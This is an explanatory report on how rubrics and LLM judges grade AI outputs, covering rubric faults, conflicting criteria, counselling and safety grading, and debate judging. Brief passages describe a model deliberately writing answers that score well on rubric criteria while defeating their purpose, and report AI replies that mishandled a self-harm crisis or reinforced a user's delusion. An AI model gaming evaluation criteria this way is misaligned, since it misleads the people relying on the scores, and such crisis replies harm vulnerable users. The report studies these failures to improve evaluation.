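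Lists of criteria written by models leave out many that experts include. In *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote criteria for 1,500 questions from HealthBench and RubricBench. The model's criteria covered between 41% and 57% of the experts' criteria, depending on how the model generated them and which judge matched the lists. Having the model start with broad qualities and divide them step by step helped slightly. The model also wrote some valid criteria that the experts had left out, so the experts' lists weren't complete either.

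A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better answer in pairs from JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and PPE, which contains people's preferences between chatbot answers.

| Rubric GPT-4o used | Correct choices, JudgeBench | Correct choices, PPE |
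|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined in several rounds | 73.3% | 73.7% |

A model that sees only the question probably writes general criteria, such as "explains its reasoning clearly", which a polished wrong answer can meet. If it also sees sample answers, it can tell how they differ. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, so the drop on PPE is better evidence about subjective tasks. On PPE, even criteria based on sample answers did slightly worse than no rubric. A stronger model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would likely write better criteria.

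The refinement starts with eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. The program discards criteria that overlap with others or that favour the answers of a weak model over those of a strong one, and it gives less weight to correlated criteria. The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20. Discarding criteria that favour the weak model is risky, because if the strong model writes needlessly long answers, the program may throw out a good criterion about brevity.

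### Common faults in criteria

Experts write faulty criteria too. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine faults, which they call RIFT. The examples here apply their list to the student who can't sleep:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Has a nice tone" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Gives advice that will work for this student", which the grader can't find out |
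| Non-atomicity | "Gives a practical step and uses plain words", which a reply can half meet |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about medicine prescribed for someone else |
| Misalignment | "Explains the biology of sleep", which the student didn't ask about |
| Rigidity | "Recommends going to bed at ten" |
| Redundancy | "Uses plain words" and "Avoids difficult words" |
| Hackability | "Mentions the exam", which a reply can do without helping |
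| Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for plain words and 1 for safety |

These faults are hard to spot by reading. Aich and colleagues planted eight of them in 60 expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. They also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more points to less essential criteria. But the "expert panel" that decided what was essential was GPT-5.5 playing five specialists, so some of these cases may be its mistakes.

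A rubric can miss serious errors that its criteria don't cover. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a model insert one medical error at a time, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, into answers to 500 HealthBench questions. The original and altered answers were then graded with the same rubric. Most often, both got the same score. The paper measures how often the original scored higher, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HealthBench's rubrics reached only 0.599, which means the original scored higher about 20 percentage points more often than the altered answer did. The rubrics of HealthBench Professional, a related test with about 2 criteria per question instead of 11, did barely better than chance.

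Clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they said the inserted error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The rubrics were especially bad at catching wrong doses and wrong thresholds, which the clinicians considered serious. A physician who writes a rubric can foresee that a reply might fail to send someone to hospital, but can't list every number that a reply might get wrong.

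A vague criterion such as "is medically accurate" covers every possible error, but the grader has to know the facts to apply it. On HealthBench, criteria written for one question distinguished the original answers from altered ones better than criteria shared between questions (0.61 against 0.54). *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that allows 30 days to return electronics and a fluent reply that tells the customer 60. A judge that has only the criterion "helpful, factual, and clear" may score this reply highly, while the criterion "gives the return period as 30 days" would catch the mistake.

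### When criteria conflict

Even clear and complete criteria may not determine which reply is better. Suppose a rubric for the sleepless student has four criteria, and two new replies meet different ones:

| Criterion | Reply C | Reply D | Teacher's points | Counsellor's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a practical step | yes | no | 4 | 2 |
| Explains why it helps | yes | no | 3 | 1 |
| Responds to the worry | no | yes | 2 | 4 |
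| Invites the student to talk more | no | yes | 1 | 3 |

Reply C scores 0.7 and Reply D scores 0.3 with the teacher's points, and the scores are reversed with the counsellor's. Both sets of points are defensible, and the two graders agree on which criteria each reply meets. If p is the share of all points that go to the two practical criteria, Reply C scores p and Reply D scores 1 − p, so Reply C wins whenever p is more than one half. Listing the criteria without fixing p therefore doesn't determine which reply wins.

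Graders may pick a winner even when the rubric doesn't decide. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told LLM judges which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, so the judges had no text to misread. The judges were to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, they had to say that the rubric didn't decide. The instructions banned weighing the criteria or counting which answer won more of them.

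Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly judged every case in which one answer was clearly better or the two were equal. In the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, the share in which they named a winner ranged from 9% to 81% across models. Some of these choices changed when the answers swapped places. All 577 that stayed the same favoured the answer that won more criteria, although the models had been told not to decide that way.

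Models that reason before answering almost never did this. In a similar test, three of them broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts. But reasoning doesn't make up for a missing rule. When GPT-6.1-sol judged the actual answers using a rubric that didn't say how to settle trade-offs, it picked a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

A rubric's author can prevent this by setting weights, ranking the criteria, or telling graders to report a conflict instead of a winner. The author could also set a partial rule, such as requiring the practical criteria to carry at least 60% of the points, which would make Reply C the winner without settling the exact weights. But the extra verdicts that partial rules allow can be less reliable. When Pan and colleagues tested partial rules on another collection of human ratings, the newly decided cases contradicted people's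 overall choices 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for cases where one answer was at least as good on everything.

Across many questions, exact weights may matter less than in the example. When Qian and colleagues kept the same criteria but combined the scores differently, judges' accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points. Gunjal and colleagues got a slightly better model when they removed the labels that marked some criteria as more important (38.8% without the labels, 37.2% with them). Changing the weights changes the winner only when each reply is better on at least one criterion and the totals are close, and many pairs don't meet both conditions.

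Disagreement about the scores on each criterion can matter more. Pan and colleagues also used each person's own criterion scores to predict which of two answers that person preferred overall. They predicted a winner only when one answer scored at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The prediction contradicted the person's choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of other people's criterion scores instead, the prediction contradicted the person's choice in 28.8%. The rule was the same both times, so the difference came from people scoring the answers differently on the criteria.

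### Checking a rubric without ground truth

When nobody knows the correct scores, researchers check a rubric indirectly. They test whether graders agree, whether the scores match some outside indicator, and whether the scores reflect differences in quality that the researchers created on purpose.

Agreement is the easiest to measure, but graders can share a mistake. In Han and Kim's experiment, clearer criteria made LLM judges agree more with each other about news summaries but didn't bring them closer to human experts. As a control, a model also rewrote the same number of less disputed criteria. Rewriting the most disputed criteria raised agreement between the judges by 0.074 more than rewriting the others did, so the choice of criteria mattered. But on all three collections of texts, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the most disputed criteria than after rewriting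 the others, though these differences were small enough to be chance.

Perhaps the disputed criteria can reasonably mean different things. A rewrite then picks one meaning, and all the judges follow it. Removing ambiguity improves reliability, but someone still has to check that the remaining meaning is the one people had in mind.

An outside indicator, such as people's preferences, a later exam result or a patient's recovery, provides evidence that doesn't come from the rubric. Roy and colleagues kept only the criteria on which people's preferred answers usually scored higher, and this raised judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. But an indicator is an imperfect measure of quality. If its correlation with true quality is 0.6, a perfect rubric will have a correlation of only 0.6 with the indicator. A worse rubric can correlate more strongly with it by sharing its bias, for example by giving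 points for length when people tend to prefer long answers.

A rubric can also match preferences on ordinary answers and still be easy to cheat. Roy and colleagues had a model write answers that would score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. At first, 46.4% of these attempts succeeded. Revising the criteria, for example by stating what should not earn points, lowered this to 36.0% and hardly changed agreement between judges.

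When researchers deliberately make one answer worse than another, they know which should win. Farrow and colleagues did this by inserting errors. Gunjal and colleagues made worse versions of answers that medical practitioners had approved, and found that a rubric helped judges of every size pick the better one. The simplest version uses an empty answer, which should meet no criterion that earns points. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) does this for its rubrics on medical evidence. "Doesn't recommend someone else's medicine" would fail this test if it earned points, because an empty answer meets it.

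This check covers only the errors that the researcher thought of. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error they had inserted, the judge caught 90.6% of the invented studies and statistics. However, the criteria specified exactly what to look for, and the judge also flagged many real studies as invented. Inserted errors are therefore better at exposing a bad rubric than at confirming a good one. A rubric that misses a hundredfold overdose clearly needs work, but one that catches it may still miss other errors.

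## How well do rubrics measure the quality of counselling?

The two school counsellors could each write a model reply to the student who can't sleep before exams, but that reply would stop being useful as soon as the student answered. Suppose a counsellor asks, as Reply B did, what worries the student most. Talking about revision makes sense if the student says "the maths paper", but not if the student says "my dad will throw me out if I fail". With three possible answers to each of five questions, there are already 3⁵ = 243 possible conversations, and a reference transcript covers only one of them.

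Whether a reply is good also depends on when the counsellor gives it. "What worries you most?" is a good question at the start but a bad one after the student has spent ten minutes explaining. An exercise to try at home may be the best part of a session if the counsellor suggests it at the end, but it can sound like a brush-off in the second minute. A grader therefore needs to see the whole session and have criteria that apply whatever the client says.

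Reference answers still work for testing what a counsellor knows. *PsychCounsel-Bench* (2025) is based on the US National Counselor Examination, and GPT-4o scored above the level needed for a licence. That is evidence of knowledge, but someone who passes an exam can still handle an upset client badly.

Other tests apply their criteria to a single reply. The best known is CounselBench, a large collection of expert ratings of answers to mental-health questions. In its prompt, which *CARE-MH* (2026) reproduces, the model is instructed to write one reply and assume there will be no further interaction. Under that instruction Reply B is almost useless, because the student can't answer its question, though it may well be the better opening in a real session. Single-reply tests can therefore favour advice over questions even when their criteria are good. EMPA scores empathy across a whole conversation.

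### Two professional instruments

Psychotherapy researchers were rating whole sessions long before chatbots existed. One of their main instruments is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). It is for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Raters score 11 skills from 0 to 6, including setting an agenda, pacing, assigning homework, and guided discovery, which means helping patients reach their own conclusions. The scale describes the even scores, and raters use the odd ones for performances in between. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, reproduce the descriptions, which for two of the skills amount to this:

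| Score | Agenda | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sets no agenda | Repeatedly misses what the patient explicitly says |
| 2 | Sets a vague or incomplete agenda | Can usually rephrase the patient's words but misses subtler signals |
| 4 | Agrees an agenda with the patient that names specific problems | Generally grasps both the words and the subtler signals |
| 6 | Also fits the agenda to the time available, sets priorities and follows it | Understands thoroughly and conveys this in words and manner |

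These descriptions assume a therapist and patient who can see or hear each other. The description of a 6 for understanding includes the therapist's tone and non-verbal responses, so someone rating a text chat has to decide what to count instead.

The other main instrument is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). Motivational interviewing helps people find their own reasons to change, for example to drink less. If the student says, "I know I should put my phone away at night, but it's the only time I relax," the first half is "change talk" and the second half is "sustain talk", an argument for carrying on as before. A counsellor who simply agrees that the phone should be put away may prompt the student to argue against it. MITI raters score how well the counsellor cultivates change talk, softens sustain talk, works as a partner and shows empathy. They also count behaviours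 such as questions and reflections (statements that repeat or develop what the client has said).

Raters need a lot of training to use these scales. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, cite studies in which MITI raters reached only fair agreement on some measures even after 39 to 40 hours of instruction and practice. The two raters in *TherapyGym* had studied CBT at graduate level and taken courses at the Beck Institute, which publishes the CTRS. Before rating anything, they watched the institute's training videos together and discussed what each score meant. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI replies in high-risk mental-health conversations, also trained its clinicians on its rubric. The written descriptions alone are evidently not enough, and raters learn much of the standard from shared examples.

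### How far trained raters agree

Huang and colleagues had seven language models act as therapists. Language models also played the patients, following profiles written for CBT training. This produced 116 dialogues of ten messages each. The two raters gave these dialogues 993 ratings without knowing which model was the therapist. Both raters scored 23 of the dialogues so that the researchers could measure how well they agreed.

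They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha also works for ordered scores, for more than two raters, and when some scores are missing.

Alpha was 0.72 for pacing, which means that the raters disagreed 28% as much as they would have by chance. It was 0.70 for homework and 0.66 for asking the patient for feedback, but 0.44 for understanding, 0.37 for interpersonal effectiveness (such as warmth and confidence), 0.35 for applying CBT techniques and 0.23 for guided discovery. The average for all 11 skills was about 0.50. An early study of the scale with human therapists, which Huang and colleagues cite, found a reliability of 0.59, so the moderate agreement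 isn't unique to chatbots.

Some of this pattern makes sense, because a rater can see whether the therapist set homework but has to infer whether a patient reached a conclusion independently or was steered towards it. However, setting an agenda is just as visible, and its alpha was only 0.46. With 23 dialogues, much of the variation may be chance. The 95% intervals for guided discovery (−0.22 to 0.68) and pacing (0.49 to 0.91) overlap.

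The researchers also wanted an LLM judge that could stand in for the experts. The best version was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the scoring descriptions and examples of each skill. On the nine skills the researchers kept, the judge agreed with the experts on how to rank the dialogues almost as much as the two experts agreed with each other. Its average rank correlation with the experts was 0.56, compared with 0.61 between the experts.

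Huang and colleagues then used the judge's scores to train a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B. They left out the scores for guided discovery and CBT techniques because the experts hadn't agreed well enough on them. That was reasonable, since those scores may be mostly noise, but guided discovery is central to CBT, and a chatbot could learn to score well on the other nine skills by telling patients what to think. The omission did no visible harm. In one comparison, the judge's score for guided discovery rose from 0.11 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the chatbot wasn't rewarded for it in training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts had disagreed more about guided discovery than about any other skill.

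The experts' own ratings are better evidence that the training worked. Without knowing which version they were reading, they gave the chatbot an average of 0.15 before training and 0.57 after. An outside clinician who rated ten sessions of each version gave 0.19 and 0.69. To check whether jargon could raise the judge's scores, the researchers also added CBT phrases to the therapist's messages in 320 sessions. The average score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228.

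A high CTRS score may still reflect good CBT more than good counselling. Huang and colleagues applied the judge to 133 sessions led by human clinicians, from a collection of motivational interviewing transcripts separately labelled as high or low quality. Given a random session from each group, the judge would score the better one higher about 93% of the time. But the high-quality sessions averaged only 0.41, with 0.16 for agenda and 0.14 for homework, while the trained chatbot averaged 0.61 over the same 11 skills with its simulated patients. The clinicians probably lost marks for leaving out things that belong to a different kind of therapy, so the gap doesn't show that a small chatbot counsels better than skilled clinicians.

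### Experts and newer models on the same sessions

Kiuchi and colleagues compared human and AI graders on 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese between an AI counsellor and an AI client. Every session opened with the same request to discuss a problem at work and continued for ten exchanges. In six sessions, the counsellor was GPT-4 Turbo with a one-line prompt to be supportive and encouraging. In another six, the same model had a structured prompt that required two reflections before each question and fixed the order of the questions. Claude 3 Opus used the structured prompt in the remaining six.

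Fifteen counselling experts rated the sessions from 1 to 5 on the four MITI scales and on overall quality, with eight to ten experts rating each session. Only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in individual experts' scores for change talk, partnership, empathy and overall quality came from differences between sessions (single-rater ICC .20 to .26). For softening sustain talk, the share was about 3% (ICC .03). Averaging many experts' scores made the other four measures much more reliable.

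The study probably understates what MITI raters can achieve. Its experts knew the scale but had no joint training for the study, because the researchers wanted the views of ordinary professionals rather than a specialised rating team. The simulated clients were also formal, repetitive and agreeable. They rarely argued against change, so the experts had little of this "sustain talk" on which to judge the counsellor. Even a clear criterion can produce meaningless scores if the work gives raters no occasion to apply it.

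Four models from 2026 graded the same sessions, three times each. All of them rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.17 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.37 for Fable 5, 1.53 for GPT-5.5 and 1.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. They also overrated the softening of sustain talk, by 0.93 to 1.50 points. They did far better on some measures; for example, Claude Opus 4.8 was on average within 0.1 points of the experts on change talk and partnership.

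The average scores for GPT-4 Turbo's sessions reveal a more serious problem than generosity:

| Grader | Partnership, one-line prompt | Partnership, structured prompt | Overall, one-line prompt | Overall, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.09 | 3.20 | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.00 | 3.19 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Fable 5 | 1.94 | 3.83 | 4.44 | 3.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.61 | 4.00 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
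| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.50 | 4.42 | 4.72 | 4.92 |

The experts thought the structured sessions were clearly better. Every model agreed with them on partnership, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 rated the one-line sessions almost half a point higher for overall quality, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the two about equally. The models' explanations suggest they disagreed with the experts because they often gave credit for a respectful tone, an orderly conversation and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts objected to directive counselling and shallow responses to emotion.

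Calculating the overall score from the specific ones would have avoided this. If each grader's overall score is the average of the four MITI scales, all four models score the structured sessions higher. For Claude Opus 4.8, the averages are only about a third of a point above the experts' overall scores. The experts' overall scores are within 0.04 points of the average of their four specific ones, so they apparently judged overall quality by much the same criteria. This is one small set of sessions, but it is a good reason to have an LLM judge score particular skills and to calculate the overall score separately.

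The ICC between a model's runs ranged from .33 to .96, depending on the model and the measure. But a model could score consistently and still differ from the experts. GPT-5.5 gave all 12 structured sessions a 4 for empathy in all three runs, while the experts' averages were 3.20 for Claude's sessions and 3.12 for GPT-4 Turbo's.

LLM judges show a similar bias when they rate single replies. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) had three experts and four older LLM judges rate replies to 1,000 people seeking support. Each person received one reply from a human and nine from language models. The judges overrated empathy by 0.58 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. They were much better at ranking the nine models by how much guidance their replies gave, with ICCs of 0.85 to 0.95. The ICCs for safety were only 0.26 to 0.69, partly because the experts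 gave all nine models between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little difference for a judge to detect.

### Grading safety

Skill and safety need separate criteria. When Huang and colleagues trained the chatbot on the nine skills alone, its average skill score rose from 0.16 to 0.53, but its safety did not improve. The judge checked whether the chatbot gave medical advice or failed to address a crisis, abuse or serious difficulty in daily life. The average rate of these four failures was 38% before training and 43% after. When the researchers also subtracted points for each failure during training, the rate fell to 13%, and the skill score was slightly higher, at 0.59.

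Experts identified 26 dialogues in which the AI therapist failed to address a risk of harm. The judge flagged 21 of them, but it also flagged 31 dialogues that the experts considered acceptable. That many false alarms may be tolerable if a person reviews each flag, but the raw count of flags would greatly exaggerate how often the therapists failed.

Judges can agree that someone is in danger and still disagree about whether the reply was safe. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had three models grade 3,000 AI messages from conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. The models' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.80 on whether a message involved a crisis but 0.24 on empathy. Among messages that involved a crisis, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 30.8% as badly handled, GPT-5.4 mini 26.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.7%.

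We can't tell from these figures whether Gemini was too lenient or the others too harsh, so the researchers compared the judges with a psychologist who had rated 173 of the messages. Gemini's scores for crisis handling averaged 1.89 points higher than the psychologist's on a scale from 0 to 5. Only about 11 of the messages had a score for crisis handling, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but one of Gemini's verdicts is alarming on its own. A user had the means of self-harm in hand, and the assistant responded warmly but did not direct the user to emergency help or involve a parent who was present. Gemini gave the reply 5 for both crisis handling and empathy, while the psychologist gave it 0 for empathy.

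All three judges tended to score warmth as empathy. The rubric allowed at most 3 points for replies that only expressed sympathy, but the judges often gave 4 or 5 to replies that the psychologist rated 1 or 2. Averaging their scores would preserve this shared error and carry some of Gemini's leniency about crises into the final score.

The psychologist could also be wrong. One reply advised a user on coming off an antidepressant, and the psychologist gave it 5 for safety while the models gave it 1 or 2. Keeman and Keeman treat this as a bias of the psychologist, who tended to accept medical advice that didn't name a dose. When they trained their own judge, they followed the stricter models on safety and the psychologist on empathy. A clinician's ratings help identify errors that the models share, but one clinician is a weak standard, particularly one who worked for the company and helped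 design the rubric.

The wording of a criterion also affects how well judges apply it. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, wrote seven yes-or-no questions about replies to people with delusions or hallucinations. Two people applied them to 64 replies, reached a kappa of .80, and then settled their disagreements. Overall kappas between three LLM judges and the agreed verdicts ranged from .56 to .75.

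A majority vote of the three judges almost always matched the human verdict on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help (.97), but not on whether it encouraged or embellished a delusion (.34). The delusion criterion covers some of the most dangerous replies. When one user described green shadows that were trying to kill them, Meta's Llama model recommended a "physical or metaphysical barrier" for protection. A rubric could include more specific questions, such as whether the reply treats the threat as real. The human verdicts need checking too. Clinicians helped write the criteria, but neither rater had clinical training.

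### Do the clients of highly rated therapists improve more?

Counselling has something close to ground truth, which is whether the client gets better. If rubric scores measure what matters to clients, the clients of higher-scoring therapists should tend to improve more. Researchers usually test this separately for adherence (how closely the therapist follows the method) and competence (how skilfully they do it).

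The correlation between competence and outcome depends on the therapy. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* summarises several meta-analyses. Across many kinds of therapy, the correlation was either small (0.17) or indistinguishable from zero (0.03 to 0.07). In CBT, it was 0.38 for depression and 0.24 for mixed disorders. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes associated with the ratings, which is about 14% in CBT for depression, 6% in CBT for mixed disorders, and 3% or less across therapies in general.

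Adherence predicts outcomes even less well. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, which covers therapy for children and adolescents, combined 29 results and found a correlation of 0.096 between adherence and outcomes, which means adherence explains a little under 1% of the variation in outcomes. The correlation was close to zero (0.006) for therapies other than CBT. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a meta-analysis of trials that compared humanistic therapy with other kinds, found no sign that adherence affected how the therapies compared.

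Unreliable ratings explain part of the weakness, because random errors in either measure lower the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcomes)

Suppose the true correlation between skill and improvement is 0.30 and the measure of improvement has a reliability of 0.8. If the skill ratings have a reliability of 0.5, researchers will on average observe a correlation of 0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.19. If the reliability is 0.2, as it was for some single experts' ratings in Kiuchi and colleagues' study, they will on average observe only 0.12.

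This can't account for everything. The review of therapy for young people generally required either good agreement between raters or scores based on several raters. If its ratings had a reliability of 0.6 and its outcome measures had a reliability of 0.8, the true correlation would still be only about 0.14.

Clients also affect the scores. A cooperative client who is already recovering makes a session easier to run well, which would raise the correlation between scores and recovery even if the therapist's skill had no effect. A therapist may also depart from the manual to help someone in trouble, which would weaken the link between adherence and recovery. Researchers can reduce these problems by rating several sessions per therapist or by having actors play the same patient for every therapist. *TherapyGym* uses simulated patients for a similar purpose. But an actor or a language model has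 no illness to recover from, so researchers can't directly test ratings of these sessions against improvement.

A correlation can also miss a difference at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study of CBT in which the most competent 10% of therapists had better outcomes and the least competent 10% had the worst, although outcomes didn't rise steadily with competence. If that pattern holds generally, a rubric could help a clinic find therapists who need more training, but a difference of a few points between two average therapists would mean very little.

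The evidence that the CTRS measures what helps clients is therefore strongest for competence in CBT for depression. For adherence, and for most other therapies, a high score is better evidence that a session followed professional standards than that the client will recover. The evidence also comes from human therapists, and different skills may matter for a chatbot. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Kiuchi and colleagues could test this, because their clients were simulated. Researchers could rate the conversations from a trial with real users and check whether those with the highest-rated conversations improved the most. Huang and colleagues cite a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in which users' symptoms of depression and anxiety improved significantly.

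## How well do rubrics measure the quality of debate?

Debate has no reference answer, because a skilled team can argue either side of a motion. If the motion is that schools should abolish exams, a good speech in favour might argue that exams damage pupils' sleep and health, and a good speech against might argue that exams are the fairest way to compare pupils from different schools. A grader who used the first speech as a reference would mark the second down for disagreeing with it.

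A model speech for each side wouldn't solve the problem because debaters, like counsellors, have to respond to what other people say. If the opposition proposes replacing one long exam with several short tests, the next speaker in favour of abolishing exams has to explain why short tests are still harmful.

### How human judges decide

The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) is a tournament for secondary-school pupils. Under WSDC's *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025), two teams of three speakers debate a motion. Each speaker has eight minutes, and then one speaker from each team gives a four-minute reply. WSDC's *Judge Training*, which the organisers adapted from the briefing for the 2023 championship, contains an analytic rubric for the main speeches:

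| Criterion | What it covers | Average speech | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Arguments, examples and rebuttal | 28 | 24–32 |
| Style | Clarity, pace and choice of words, but not accent | 28 | 24–32 |
| Strategy | Addressing the right issues, use of time, consistency | 14 | 12–16 |
| **Total** | | **70** | **60–80** |

The same speech can gain marks on one criterion and lose them on another. If a team's third speaker successfully answers an argument that the first two ignored, the answer raises the content score, but its lateness lowers the strategy score.

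However, judges choose the winner by comparing the teams on the main issues, not by total score. They first identify those issues, such as whether exams harm health and whether anything fairer could replace them. They then decide which team won each issue and how much each issue matters, relying where possible on the reasons the teams gave. The team that won most of the important issues wins the debate. Judges must then make their scores agree with that verdict, so a judge who gave the losing team more points has to change them. Because the rules require scores and results to match at this tournament, a match is not evidence that the rubric is valid.

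Judges are also trained not to compare a speech with what they would have said themselves. They can't penalise a team for omitting an argument, or for making one that the judge could rebut but the other team didn't. They can't use specialist knowledge either. In an example from the training, a team says that the UK produced 1 million electric cars last year, and the other team doesn't challenge it. A judge who knows that the real number is 39,000 can't reject the argument for that reason. This keeps the contest between the two teams, but it also means that a speech can score well even if it's wrong.

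The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) uses a different format, British Parliamentary, in which judges rank four teams of two from first to fourth. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) tells judges to imagine an "ordinary intelligent voter" who is well informed, has no opinion on the motion and isn't fooled by fallacies or deception. The team that would best persuade this voter within the rules wins. Judges don't score reasoning and style separately, because good delivery doesn't make a weak reason persuasive, and judges have to understand a good reason to be persuaded by it. The manual has a newer edition, from the 2026 championship, but WSDC's training describes British Parliamentary judging in the same way.

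### LLM judges and opening speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models as judges of 631 opening speeches on 76 topics. Of the speeches, 152 were transcripts of expert debaters. The other 479 came from six older computer systems, including GPT-2 and IBM's Project Debater, and some of these systems assembled speeches from arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech for an earlier study.

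The raters gave each speech a single score from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that "This speech is a good opening speech to support the topic". They didn't score argument, evidence or style separately, so the study measures how well LLM judges reproduce people's overall impressions rather than testing a debate rubric. It also leaves out rebuttal, since an opening speaker has nothing to answer yet.

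Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and Qwen 2.5 72B agreed with them slightly better. Each model's ranking of the speeches was also compared with the average human scores, using a version of Kendall's tau, and judges with a tau above 0.5 were classed as strong. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means the judge and the people put 75% of pairs of speeches in the same order. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters consistently did worse, but some advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3, also did poorly.

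Strong judges were harsher than people, especially on computer-generated speeches. Qwen 2.5 72B and people both gave the expert debaters about 4 on average, but Qwen gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Differences in the spread of scores probably also explain why Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa with people than Llama 3.1 70B, even though it was worse at ranking the speeches.

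The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. Five of the best judges each gave these speeches a higher average rating than the expert debaters' speeches. Judges may favour text from their own model family, but that can't fully explain this result, because the five included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B.

This is still weak evidence that GPT-4.1 was the better debater, because no people rated its speeches. The researchers had compared the judges with people only on speeches by humans and by systems from the GPT-2 era. GPT-4.1 also wrote tidy paragraphs with a clear introduction and summary, while the experts' speeches were transcripts of people talking. A judge that overrates neat writing would score GPT-4.1 higher even if its arguments were no better.

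Newer judges can give very consistent scores for whole debates. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 284 debates between AI systems from 1 to 10 on how the arguments developed, how well the speakers engaged with each other, the quality of the final arguments, and the debate overall. When it scored 20 of the debates again, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 1.00, depending on the scale, which is evidence that the scores are reliable but not that they measure the quality of the debates.

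### Judging one speech at a time

In *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) tried to improve LLM judges by dividing up the task. Their system reads a debate one speech at a time and uses its notes on earlier speeches to analyse the next one. It does this separately for argument, sources and language, and then combines the analyses to choose a winner. For tournament debates, it also separately analyses how the teams' arguments clash.

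They tested it on PanelBench, which has 100 written debates from DebateArt, a website where users vote on the winner, and transcripts of 22 British Parliamentary debates from major tournaments. For the online debates, a win for the side in favour counts as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the side against as 1. The error in the table is the root mean square difference between the judge's verdict and the real one, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

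| Judge | Error, online debates | Correct winner, tournament debates |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, whole debate at once | 51.2 | 0% |
| GPT-4, whole debate at once | 46.6 | 35% |
| ChatGPT, one speech at a time | 48.7 | 30% |
| ChatGPT, separate dimensions | 45.0 | 12% |
| Debatrix (ChatGPT with both) | 41.8 | 52% |

Dividing the task clearly helped, but the results were still poor. A judge that called every online debate a tie would have an error of 48.2, lower than ChatGPT's when it read the whole debate. That error is fairly hard to match, because a judge that always names a winner would have to be right in about 77% of the decided debates.

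For the tournament debates, much of the gain came from overcoming ChatGPT's limit on how much text it could read at once. The average debate nearly reached that limit, so ChatGPT completed only 14% of its judgements when given the whole debate. Current models can read much longer texts.

In 16 of the 22 debates, two of the four teams advanced to the next round, and naming either one counted as correct. Picking a team at random would therefore have been right (6 × ¼ + 16 × ½)/22 = 43% of the time. Debatrix did only a little better than this, and GPT-4 did worse. GPT-4 chose the team that spoke last in 56 of its 66 verdicts, although that team won only 6 of the 22 debates. Liang and colleagues suspect that the last team seemed more convincing because nobody had a chance to answer it.

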